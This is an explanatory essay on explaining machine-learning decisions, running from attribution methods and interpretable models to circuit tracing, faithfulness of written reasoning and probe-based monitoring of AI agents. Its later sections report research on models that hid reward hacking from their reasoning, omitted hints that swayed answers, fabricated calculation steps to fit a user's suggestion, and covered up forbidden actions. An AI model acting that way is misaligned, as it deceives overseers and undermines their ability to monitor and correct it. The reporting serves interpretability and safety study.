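IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

F is the network, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. A computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations. The attributions add up to the difference between the network's output for the actual input and its output for the baseline. Two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions, even if their internal structures differ. Sundararajan and colleagues showed that several rival methods lack this property.

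The loan formula shows the difference between the two methods if L and D can take any value between 0 and 1. The gradient for income is 0.2 + 0.2D, which is 0.4 for the refused applicant because her D is 1. Her gradient for defaults is also 0.4. The two add up to 0.8, but the formula's output for her is only 0.6 higher than for an applicant with no problems. Along the line from that applicant to her, the gradient for income rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.4, so its average is 0.3, the same as the Shapley value.

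Integrated gradients and the Shapley formula can assign credit differently. One example is a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, where the inputs are 1 and 3 and the baseline is 0 for both. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1, while the Shapley formula divides it equally between the two inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of these answers is somewhat subjective.

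The baseline matters here too. For pictures, Sundararajan and colleagues suggested a completely black image, on which the network's output is near zero. But the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so a black pixel gets no credit, even if it belongs to a black dog that the network has recognised. For text, a network represents each word as a list of numbers, and the usual baseline sets all of these to zero.

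Grad-CAM works on larger regions than pixels. It applies to convolutional networks, which scan an image for patterns and record in a grid, called a feature map, where each pattern occurs. Grad-CAM usually takes the last set of these maps, in which the patterns tend to be parts of objects. For a label such as "cat", it first calculates how strongly each map k affects the label's score y:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y / ∂Aₖ(i, j)

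Aₖ(i, j) is the value of map k in the cell at row i and column j, and Z is the number of cells, so αₖ is an average gradient. Grad-CAM then adds up the maps, each multiplied by its weight, and sets negative results to zero:

Heat map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ)

In Selvaraju and colleagues' photograph of a cat and a dog, the heat map for "cat" covers only the cat, whereas earlier gradient methods produced nearly identical maps for "cat" and "dog". The map is coarse, however, with a grid of only 14 by 14 cells in the networks they used, so a user can see that the network relied on the cat but not whether it relied on the stripes or the ears.

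### Counterfactual explanations

A loan applicant may care less about how much each factor contributed to her score than about what would have got her the loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explanations that tell her what would have changed the decision. In their example, a lender tells someone with an income of £30,000 that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. They wanted to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time. They also argued that lenders would resist such explanations less, because giving them does not require disclosing how the model works.

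To find a counterfactual, a program looks for an altered input x′ that is close to the original x and produces a target output y′. It minimises

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalizes missing the target, and d(x, x′) is the distance between the two inputs. The program raises λ, which increases the penalty, until the output is close enough to the target.

In the loan example, suppose the target is 0.4, the highest score that still gets a loan, and each changed fact adds 1 to the distance. The quantity to minimize is then 0.16λ if the applicant is left as she is, 1 if either her low income or her defaults are removed, and 0.04λ + 2 if both are removed. When λ is above 6.25, the two single changes tie for the lowest value. The bank can tell her that she would have got the loan with an adequate income, or with her present income and no recent defaults.

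This answer is more useful to her than a pair of 0.3s. If the bank has recorded someone else's defaults under her name, she knows that correcting the mistake will get her the loan. But she does not learn how close she would then be to the threshold, or how the model treats other people. If the bank mentions only her income, she will not find out that clearing her record would also have been enough.

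The result depends heavily on how the program measures distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, and looked for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With a simple measure of distance, the program proposed grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4, which are impossible on a scale that ends at about 4. They got sensible results by dividing each change by the amount that the input typically varies:

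d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of input k, the median distance of people's values from the median value. This measure also favours changing only a few inputs, which makes the answer easier to state.

One student would have received an average prediction if the student had scored 33.5 on the exam instead of 28 and had been white. The counterfactuals for both Black students among the five examples changed their race, which is direct evidence that the network used race. The counterfactuals for the three white students did not mention race, though the same network scored them. Wachter and colleagues therefore warn that the absence of race from a counterfactual is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

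An applicant who wants to get a loan next time also needs a change that she can make. A program can meet this demand by searching only among feasible changes:

minimise d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) < 0.5 and x′ ∈ A

A is the set of situations the applicant could realistically reach. She might find better-paid work, but she cannot undo past defaults, only wait until they no longer count as recent. One change can also cause others. A new job may raise her income but reset her length of employment, which many lenders also consider. The original method ignores such connections, although Wachter and colleagues suggested calculating the effect of a higher income together with a change of career.

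Explanations should not be limited to feasible changes when someone wants to challenge a decision. Freiesleben and König point out that nobody can become younger, so advice about what to do next should leave out age. But an applicant who would have got the loan at a different age may have grounds for a complaint, and a bank that offers only feasible changes will never give her evidence of this.

### Methods in use in 2025 and 2026

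These methods remain standard. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* called SHAP an industry standard in 2021. All 15 of Dhaini and colleagues' interviewees relied on methods from the same family as LIME and SHAP. In February 2026, Tajouri and colleagues chose SHAP and LIME to illustrate credit scoring. These sources don't show how many organisations use each method.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the fullest recent account of which feature attribution methods experts prefer. It appeared in July 2026, but its literature search ended in April 2025, so it describes the field at about that time.

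| Kind of data | Preferred methods include | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Tables, such as loan records | TreeSHAP, Kernel SHAP, LIME | Correlated inputs, choice of SHAP version |
| Images | Integrated gradients, expected gradients, Grad-CAM, HiResCAM | Choice of baseline, unrealistic altered images |
| Text, for classification | Integrated gradients, relevance propagation | Meaning depends on how words combine |
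| Text generated by large language models | None yet | Cost, randomness, what to count as an input |

Several of these methods fix problems in the original ones. TreeSHAP quickly calculates exact Shapley values for models built from many decision trees, so no sampling is needed. For tabular data, Sarpong and Commey recommend its interventional version as the default, supplemented by the conditional version when inputs are closely related. Expected gradients replaces the single baseline of integrated gradients with an average over many real examples. For images, Sarpong and Commey consider an all-zero baseline, such as a black image, almost always wrong and prefer a blurred or average one. HiResCAM drops Grad-CAM's averaging step because that step could produce heat maps that did not match what the network had relied on. Relevance propagation passes the score backwards through the network,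 layer by layer, while keeping the total constant.

Other researchers have tried to avoid unrealistic inputs by training another model to fill in missing values plausibly. The explanation then depends on the quality of that model, which also needs checking. Faster or more stable calculations do not guarantee a faithful explanation, since researchers have found attributions that mislead people about what a model did.

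Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method depends on assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. In their example, an analyst explaining a credit model with 14 inputs names the SHAP version, states that the baseline consists of 1,000 past records, and warns that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71. If lenders followed the checklist, a regulator could see whether income received a low attribution because of the model or because of the baseline, though few applicants would be able to use the same information.

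Large language models are the hardest to explain. A credit model produces one number from a fixed list of facts, while a language model produces a long series of words, chosen partly at random. An analyst must first decide whether to explain a single word, the whole reply or its correctness, and whether to treat the inputs as word fragments, sentences, instructions or entire retrieved documents. Integrated gradients also needs dozens of passes through the model for each explanation, which takes a great deal of computation when the model has a trillion parameters.

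## Using models simple enough to read

If the bank used a model that its staff could read, it would not need a second program to estimate what the model had done, and nobody would have to choose a baseline. Cynthia Rudin argues that banks, courts and hospitals should use such models whenever the stakes are high.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin made her case in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). It has four steps:

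1. A post-hoc explanation that always agreed with the model would be the model, and the bank could throw the original away.
2. An explanation that sometimes disagrees cannot be trusted in the case at hand. If it matches the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time.
3. Where the data are tables of meaningful facts, such as age, debts or past arrests, an interpretable model is usually as accurate as an opaque one.
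4. High-stakes decisions based on such tables should therefore not depend on opaque models.

The first step holds only for explanations meant to replace the whole model. A statement about one case can be true without being complete. For example, the bank can tell the applicant that she would have got the loan without her recent defaults, and check this by running the network once more with the defaults removed. Rudin objects that such statements leave out too much, and that the smallest change for one person may not be the smallest for another.

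The 90% argument has a similar limit, because the bank can check whether the explanation's prediction matches the network's for this applicant. A match doesn't show that the reasons are the same, though. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear formula to the scores, found that the formula depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a formula that uses race can produce scores similar to those of a model that doesn't. This example supports her distrust of post-hoc explanations better than the 90% figure does.

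She also points to practical problems. COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge who cannot see the formula may not know that. COMPAS also needs more than 130 facts about each person. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error.

In her August 2026 interview with AIhub, Rudin said that loan decisions are among the problems whose data are too noisy to support a complex model. She accepts opaque models where mistakes matter little, as in advertising, or where a person can correct the output, as when software outlines organs on a scan.

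### Kinds of readable model

A decision tree is a series of questions, and a sparse tree has only a few. For the loan, the questions would be whether the applicant's income is low and, if so, whether she has recent defaults. Rule lists are similar. Rudin compares COMPAS with one that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida.

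Older programs built trees one question at a time, which could produce 200 conditions where five would do. Newer ones look for the whole model that minimises

Share of training cases misclassified + λ × size

The size of a rule list is the number of rules. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point.

A scoring system adds up a few whole-number points. One of Rudin's examples predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. It adds a point for two or more earlier arrests and another for release between the ages of 18 and 24, subtracts one for release at 40 or over, and has two other items about arrests. The total gives the risk:

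Risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − points))

One point means a risk of 50.0%, and two points mean 73.1%. Doctors have written scoring cards like this one by hand for decades, but a program chose this card's items and points from data. According to Duke Magazine's *Beyond AI's Black Box*, hospitals use 2HELPS2B, a card from Rudin's team, to predict seizures after a stroke or brain injury.

A generalised additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

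Score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

β₀ is a starting value, and f₁ might show how risk changes with age. In a linear model, risk must rise or fall with age at a constant rate, but a curve can fall and then level off. The best-known version, the explainable boosting machine (EBM), builds its curves from many small decision trees.

Many additive models also include terms for pairs of inputs, like the LD term in the loan formula. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) uses three such terms to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic. For one passenger, the terms add 0.005, −2.012 and 0.097 to a starting value of −0.010. The total of about −1.92 corresponds to a 13% chance of survival. On bicycle-rental data, Koike found that including pair terms cut an EBM's typical error from 99.8 to 49.4. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models still lose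 accuracy when the outcome depends mainly on combinations of many inputs.

Case-based networks compare a new image with stored examples and show the user the closest ones. Rudin's team is developing one that diagnoses breast cancer and shows the radiologist the earlier scans it relied on.

### Why an accurate simple model may exist

Many different models often fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. The Rashomon set contains all the models that are about equally accurate. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) defines it as the models whose error on the training data is below a chosen threshold:

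Rashomon set = {f in F : error(f) ≤ lowest error + ε}

F is the family of models under consideration, and ε is the extra error the analyst will tolerate. In the loan example, a simpler model of this kind is 0.15 + 0.3L + 0.3D. Its four scores, 0.15, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.75, each differ from the loan model's by 0.05, but they lead to the same decisions at the threshold of 0.5.

*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives conditions under which a large Rashomon set must contain a simple model. In the argument, each model is a point, and models with similar outputs are close together. Suppose every complicated model has a simple one within a distance δ, as a smooth curve can often follow a wiggly one closely. A Rashomon set that contains a complicated model and every model within δ of it must then also contain a simple one. If the set contains four such regions that do not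 overlap, it contains at least four simple models.

Noise in the data tends to enlarge the Rashomon set, the set of models that do about equally well. Two borrowers with identical records may behave differently because one later loses her job. A complicated model that fits such accidents does badly on new applicants, so the analyst switches to a simpler family, in which a larger share of the models do about equally well. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, concludes that a large Rashomon set and a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity do not generally occur together. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) describes a competition dataset for which the organisers thought no accurate interpretable model existed, but Rudin's group found two, each of a different form.

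The proof assumes that simple models can imitate complicated ones, which may not be true of a given problem. "Simple" here means belonging to a smaller family of functions, such as polynomials of lower degree, so a person may still be unable to read a simple model. *In Pursuit of Simplicity*, a dissertation on the subject, points out that finding the simple model is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

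A large Rashomon set also limits what a bank can learn from reading one model. The bank would learn how its own model works, but not what makes people default, because, as Rudin told AIhub, an input that is important in one good model may be unimportant in another.

### Accuracy on tables of data

In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven additive models with seven common machine learning models on 20 datasets. After 68,500 training runs, they found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

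Since then, the opaque models have improved. A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained in advance on a large number of tables, many of them artificial. A bank, for example, can give it past loans and a new application, and it predicts the outcome without further training. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) compares one of these models, TabICLv2, with an EBM, logistic regression (a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes) and CatBoost, an opaque combination of many decision trees. The comparison covers four collections of classification problems, with at most 1,600 training rows per problem.

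| Mean accuracy | CC-18 | TabArena-Lite | TALENT | BeyondArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 (opaque) | 87.2% | 88.0% | 83.0% | 83.9% |
| CatBoost (opaque) | 84.9% | 86.6% | 79.9% | 82.4% |
| EBM (additive) | 84.0% | 86.5% | 77.9% | 82.5% |
| Logistic regression (linear) | 76.4% | 80.6% | 73.8% | 78.0% |

The EBM roughly matches CatBoost's accuracy on two collections and trails it by one or two percentage points on the others. It trails TabICLv2 by 1.4 to 5.1 points, which means TabICLv2 makes 14 to 51 more correct predictions per 1,000 cases.

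The TabArena leaderboard, which covers 51 datasets, shows a wider gap. It uses Elo ratings, in which a lead of 400 points corresponds to ten expected wins for every loss (*TabPFN-3*, 2026). In the October 2026 ranking in *TabAbax* (2026), the best EBM entry has 1,254 points, CatBoost has 1,400 and the leading foundation model, Kumo-Tabular, has 1,957. Elo counts wins regardless of their margin. A second measure compares each method's error on a dataset with the lowest error on that dataset. On average, the lowest error is 20.6% below the EBM's.

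This lead is recent. *TabArena* (2025) ranked its top method only 37 points ahead of LightGBM, another combination of decision trees. By October 2026 the gap had grown to 547 points. Rudin had written in July 2025 that complex neural networks had made no real progress on many noisy problems "because they can't". The later rankings are evidence against such a strong claim, although they do not separate noisy datasets from clean ones.

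The new models also do well on loans, one of Rudin's examples. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults. Foundation models had the best average results, and their advantage was largest where there were few past loans or few defaults.

The size of the loss also depends on which readable model the bank picks. *XNNTab* (2025) scores models from 0 to 1 on how well they identify each class. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.701, almost matching an opaque model's 0.716. On another, logistic regression scored 0.476 and a decision tree 0.844, against 0.942 for the opaque model. Rudin suggests that Breiman believed in a trade-off because he counted only linear models and poorly optimised trees as simple.

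She also argues that readable models help people find errors in the data, a benefit these benchmarks cannot test because their datasets are fixed. When she worked on New York's power grid, the methods differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Engineers who could read the simple models then found mistakes in the data, and correcting them improved accuracy more than changing the method had. Her evidence comes mainly from her own projects, but a bank with messy records could benefit in the same way.

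In 2018 Rudin suggested that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to use an opaque model if an equally accurate interpretable one exists. On the newest figures, a bank could often avoid such a rule by showing that its opaque model is a point or two more accurate. Her weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. This is easier to defend because others could then judge whether the extra accuracy is worth the loss of transparency.

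Eisenberg and colleagues try to reduce that loss. Their method uses TabICLv2 to find past cases similar to the new one, then fits a linear formula to them. It is 1.1 points less accurate than TabICLv2 on average over 386 tests. A person can read the formula but can't see how TabICLv2 chose the cases. An input with a weight of zero in the formula may still have affected that choice.

### Images and language

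Rudin's theory also predicts that simple models will be less accurate than complicated ones at tasks such as recognizing objects in photographs. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so its label contains little noise, and a complicated network can learn much more than a simple model. A short list of rules about pixels would also be hard to understand even if it worked, because a single pixel means nothing by itself.

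Rudin proposes case-based networks for images, and *Interpretable Machine Learning* reports that they can be as accurate as unrestricted networks, but they are only partly readable. A radiologist can see which earlier scan the network matched to the new one, though the network measures similarity through layers of computation that nobody can follow. Rudin told AIhub that researchers have no idea how to make large language models interpretable, because they do not know what interpretability would mean for such models.

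### Readable by whom

Even with tabular data, a model that its designers consider interpretable may be unreadable to other people. Koike complains that the shapes an EBM learns are often so irregular that practitioners cannot interpret them or check them against what they know. Koike's model allows only smooth hills and valleys. On the bicycle data, this more readable model was less accurate, with a typical error of 66.0 compared with 49.4 for the EBM with pairs.

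Trees have the same problem. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. They limited trees to six levels because deeper ones can have hundreds or thousands of nodes, but even six levels of yes-or-no questions can lead to 64 endpoints. They measured readability only by size, such as the number of nodes, because people's judgements are hard to standardise. Their results therefore cannot show whether a loan officer, let alone an applicant, would understand any of the models.

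Rudin says that the meaning of "interpretable" depends on the field, and that an interpretable model should be useful to someone or be consistent with what experts know about the subject. A scorecard that helps a doctor would qualify even if the patient could not understand it. A bank with an interpretable model may still have to explain it in terms its customers understand.

### The loan rule

The bank's own formula and threshold are easy to restate as one rule. The bank refuses an applicant only if she has both a low income and recent defaults, because only that combination scores above 0.5. The applicant can see why the bank refused her, what would have changed the result and how the bank treats everyone else. The rule is a complete and entirely faithful explanation of how the facts about her led to the refusal.

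Being able to read a bank's lending rule gives an applicant no reason to think that the rule is a good one. A rule that refused everyone from a particular postcode would be just as easy to read. *FlagGAM* (2026), which proposes readable rules for uses such as credit screening, warns that they may reflect bias or measurement errors. Readability does make a rule easier to challenge. To answer a challenge, the bank would need two things that the model doesn't contain: evidence about past borrowers and a defence of its lending policy.

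## Reading a network's internals and its own account of itself

A bank can replace a credit-scoring network with a rule that its staff can read, but nobody knows how to do that with a large language model. Analysts also have no preferred attribution method for the text it generates. To find out why a language model gave an answer, researchers either examine the computation inside the network or ask the model for an explanation. The two methods sometimes give conflicting results.

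### Why look inside

LIME and SHAP work from a model's outputs, so they cannot distinguish two networks that give the same outputs on every input the methods test. Suppose one network has learned the bank's formula and another has memorised the four scores. If tested only on those four cases, each method would give the same explanation of the applicant's refusal for both networks. A developer might still want to know which network the bank has, because the two could differ on a case outside the training data, such as an applicant with a middling income.

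Mechanistic interpretability tries to describe the computation itself. Barez and colleagues argue for it mainly on safety grounds. Developers usually check a model by testing its behaviour, but a deceptive model could behave well in tests and badly afterwards. Barez and colleagues also warn that understanding of how models work may fall further behind what models can do. But they doubt whether current methods can catch the failures that behavioural tests miss.

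### Features and sparse autoencoders

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and produces one new token at a time. Each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations. A single neuron supplies one of these numbers and often responds to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

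The usual explanation is superposition. A network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a pattern across many neurons, and the patterns overlap. Researchers call such a pattern a feature. To separate the features, they often train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to copy the activations in two steps:

z = max(0, Wh + b)

ĥ = Vz + c

Here h is the list of activations, z gives the strength of each feature, and ĥ is the copy. W, V, b and c are numbers that the autoencoder learns. Training minimises

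|h − ĥ|² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term penalises an inaccurate copy, and the second penalises the total strength of the features, so only a few are active on any one text. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

The penalty can also make the autoencoder identify the wrong features. Suppose a network has only two neurons and uses the pattern (1, 0) for low income, (0, 1) for defaults and (0.7, 0.7) for bankruptcy. An applicant's file produces the activations (1, 1). The autoencoder could reproduce them with the income and default features at strength 1 each, a total of 2, or with the bankruptcy feature alone at about 1.4. The penalty favors the lower total, so the autoencoder would use the bankruptcy feature even if the file mentioned only a low income and defaults.

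### Tracing a circuit

A list of features shows what a network represents at some point, but not how it gets from there to an output. A circuit is a set of connected features that carries out a task. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. Their tool, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, has 30 million features and imitates part of the computation in each layer as well as the activations.

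The researchers used this imitation to draw attribution graphs. Each point in a graph is a feature active on a particular prompt, and each arrow shows how strongly one feature raises or lowers another. Extra points, called error nodes, stand for what the imitation failed to reproduce. The researchers then removed the weakest parts of the graph and grouped related features by hand.

When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model correctly answered Austin. It could have memorised the answer, or it could have identified the state as Texas and then retrieved its capital. The graph contained both a direct connection from Dallas to Austin and a path through features for Texas.

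A graph drawn from an imitation is only a hypothesis about the original model. Lindsey and colleagues tested that hypothesis by changing features inside the original model while it processed the same prompt.

| Change inside the model | Effect |
|---|---|
| Suppress the Dallas features | The Texas features weaken, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress the features for "capital" | The features that promote naming a capital weaken, but Texas hardly changes |
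| Suppress the features that promote naming a capital | The model answers with something other than a capital |
| Replace the Texas features with California features | The model answers Sacramento |

The replacement is the most convincing test. The researchers substituted California features, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and predicted a specific new answer. Changing "Dallas" to "Oakland" in the prompt would have shown only that the answer depends on the city. By changing the state features and leaving the prompt alone, they showed that the model uses the state as an intermediate step.

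Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successes. Even a successful graph shows only a small fraction of the mechanism. The method also takes as given which earlier words the model draws on at each point, so it cannot explain why the model used one part of a document and ignored another.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

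Lindsey and colleagues also traced how the same model adds 36 and 59, which it does by two routes at once. One uses the numbers' rough sizes to estimate a sum near 92. The other uses only the last digits. Some of its features respond to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and promote a sum ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9), which is the method schools teach. When they traced how the model produced 95 in this conversation, they found the same features as before.

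The reply is mostly wrong about how the network got its answer. It correctly says that 6 and 9 give a final 5, a fact the network does use. But the researchers found no carrying and no separate sum of the tens, and the reply leaves out the network's rough estimate.

The model's reply is still a good reason to believe that the sum is 95. Anyone can check the steps on paper, and they would support the answer just as well if a pocket calculator had produced it. The reply justifies the output without explaining how the model reached it. It is also a rationalisation, because the model offered it as an account of what it had done.

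A rationalisation does not require an intention to deceive. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add separately, as training adjusted its parameters until its answers were right. Nothing in this training forces the model's explanations to match the way it adds.

The researchers also tested the last-digit features on a journal citation. The model had to supply the year for volume 36 of *Polymer*, which it could get by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the features for 6 plus 9 with those for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The features therefore affect the model's arithmetic, though the graph may still miss other routes.

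A model's explanation can also match its internals. In a medical example, a woman 30 weeks pregnant had severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a headache, nausea and high blood pressure. When asked for one more symptom to check, the model answered visual disturbances and wrote that the case suggested pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Its internal features for pre-eclampsia were active before the word appeared in the prompt or the reply. When the researchers suppressed those features, the answer changed to decreased appetite, which fits a disorder of the bile ducts or gallbladder. The stated reason was therefore at least part of the real one. A doctor who read only this reply and the earlier one about the sum could not have told which explanation was faithful.

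### Results and setbacks in 2025 and 2026

Examining a model's internals can reveal information missing from its own account. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the program that scored its answers, and penalised for talking about those flaws. A feature for the flaws was active in all 100 short conversations they tested, but in only one of them after they removed the conversation format. One flaw was that the program gave higher scores to poems followed by a rhyme about the poem. Suppressing the related features cut the probability of such a rhyme from about 48% to 12%.

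Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) that Claude models have a small set of internal patterns that they can put into words and use flexibly in reasoning. Much more processing happens outside this set. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), each pattern corresponds to a word, and Claude can report these patterns more readily than the rest of its processing. This could help explain the addition case if the two routes lie outside the set, but that is a guess.

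The technique behind this result, the Jacobian lens, estimates how small changes in the activations at one layer affect the words the model is likely to produce later. It averages these effects over many positions in many texts. By October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, 2026) had found that some positions add so much noise that they corrupt the average. Their revised lens groups similar activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. In preliminary tests, it detected the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens did.

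Sparse autoencoders have had more serious problems. Barez and colleagues note that some features never activate, some duplicate one another, and some change when the same training starts from different random numbers. The last fault matters for accountability because two analysts could both follow the method correctly and still give different accounts of the same output.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire questions whether researchers need autoencoders at all, arguing that the field misread the early evidence for superposition. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of one much-studied image model were interpretable. After later improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data, 99 to 100% of them were easy to interpret. Cammarata also reports understanding most neurons in far larger models, including language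 models, but calls the general claim a working hypothesis. If it is right, the field has spent years on unnecessary work, but its goal is closer than most people thought.

Two leading teams have given up complete understanding as their main aim. In December 2025, Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and their colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to specific safety problems where they could measure progress. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar shift at Anthropic towards work likely to help within about 18 months. Lindsey's main reason was that safety staff already need these tools to investigate misbehaviour.

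### Reasoning written before an answer

Reasoning models write out a long train of thought before they answer. This text is easier to read than a graph of features, and it affects the answer, because the model generates each token from the ones before it. But the text may leave out other things that affected the answer.

In April 2025 Anthropic published a test of this on its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The test had three steps:

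1. Ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, for example that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. Some hints were right and some deliberately wrong.
2. Pick out the cases in which the model used the hint.
3. Check whether the written reasoning mentions it.

Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average and R1 in 39%. Further training raised the rate at first, but The Decoder reports that it levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. The researchers also let models learn to exploit flaws in a scoring system, which the models disclosed in fewer than 2% of cases.

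Unlike the addition example, this design doesn't require tracing a circuit. If adding the hint changes the answer, the hint mattered, and reasoning that leaves it out is incomplete. But using a hint takes so little work that a model can do it without writing anything down, and Anthropic's researchers limited their conclusion to tasks of this kind. On a long problem, a model may have to write down its intermediate steps to reach the answer, and the text should then reveal more.

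*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the reasoning with the final answer in 10,506 cases where a misleading hint influenced openly available reasoning models.

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 3,402 (32.4%) | 5,820 (55.4%) |
| Reasoning omits the hint | 48 (0.5%) | 1,236 (11.8%) |

The reasoning mentioned the hint in 87.8% of cases, while the answer mentioned it in only 32.8%. The first figure is far higher than Anthropic's, but the two are hard to compare because the models and hints differed, and because the 2026 study searched for keywords, which would count reasoning that mentioned a hint only to dismiss it. The difference between the reasoning and the answer is more informative, because the same search produced both figures. In more than half of these cases, someone who read only the answer would have missed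 an influence that the reasoning mentioned.

*Lie to Me* (2026) finds that faithfulness varies widely between model families, so a rate measured on one model does little to predict the rate for another. In every family, the models were less likely to admit following a hint that applied social pressure than one that involved breaking a rule. If this carries over to lending, a note giving a manager's opinion of the applicant could sway a model's recommendation, and the model could be especially unlikely to mention it.

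Circuit tracing can show how a misleading train of thought arises. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a calculation that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that the user had got 4 as the final result. The model could not work out the cosine. It wrote down 0.8 as if it had calculated it, but the traced circuit showed that it had divided the suggested 4 by 5. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for the division moved the model away from 0.8, and when the researchers suggested other results, its reasoning consistently arrived at those. On an easier problem, the square root of 64, it got the right answer whatever they suggested.

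Tests that depend on hints may be becoming less useful. Anthropic has reported that some later models no longer follow the hints, which leaves nothing to measure, though other researchers dispute this. Models' written reasoning may also be getting less informative. In a December 2026 update, Lindsey wrote that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that can solve a long problem silently has less need to write down its steps.

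### What someone accountable for a decision can use now

Suppose a language model reads a loan application and recommends refusing it. The loan officer can ask the model for reasons and check them against the file and the bank's policy. If the reasons are sound, the officer can adopt them and defend them as grounds for refusal, but cannot honestly tell the applicant that they produced the recommendation. A better way to find out whether a particular fact affected the recommendation would be to remove it from the file and run the model again several times, because its replies vary.

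A circuit is unlikely to help the officer. Tracing one requires specialists, who may find nothing, and access to the network's activations, which companies that sell a model over the internet do not normally give customers. Developers are in a better position. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team has helped investigate cases in which the company's models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and has helped explain the causes publicly.

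Banks have begun to experiment with a more limited use, monitoring. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2025), quantitative analysts at Barclays, presented what they believed was the first application of mechanistic interpretability in finance, and noted that few organisations had adopted such methods. They discussed their monitoring method in October 2026 on a podcast, *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026). In *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue*, published the same month, Mannix (2026) described the method as a research setup, so its existence is not evidence that the bank relies on it in daily business.

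The system watches agents, which are language models that act through external tools, for example by looking up a balance sheet or placing a trade. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in a second paper called *Beyond the Black Box*, explain how it works. Just before each action, a sparse autoencoder converts the model's activations into features. A simple formula, called a probe, then estimates the probability that the step requires a tool:

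p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·z + b))

The list z holds the feature strengths, w gives each a weight, and b is a constant. Another probe rates the next action as low, medium or high risk. The bank could then allow the action, send it to a person or block it.

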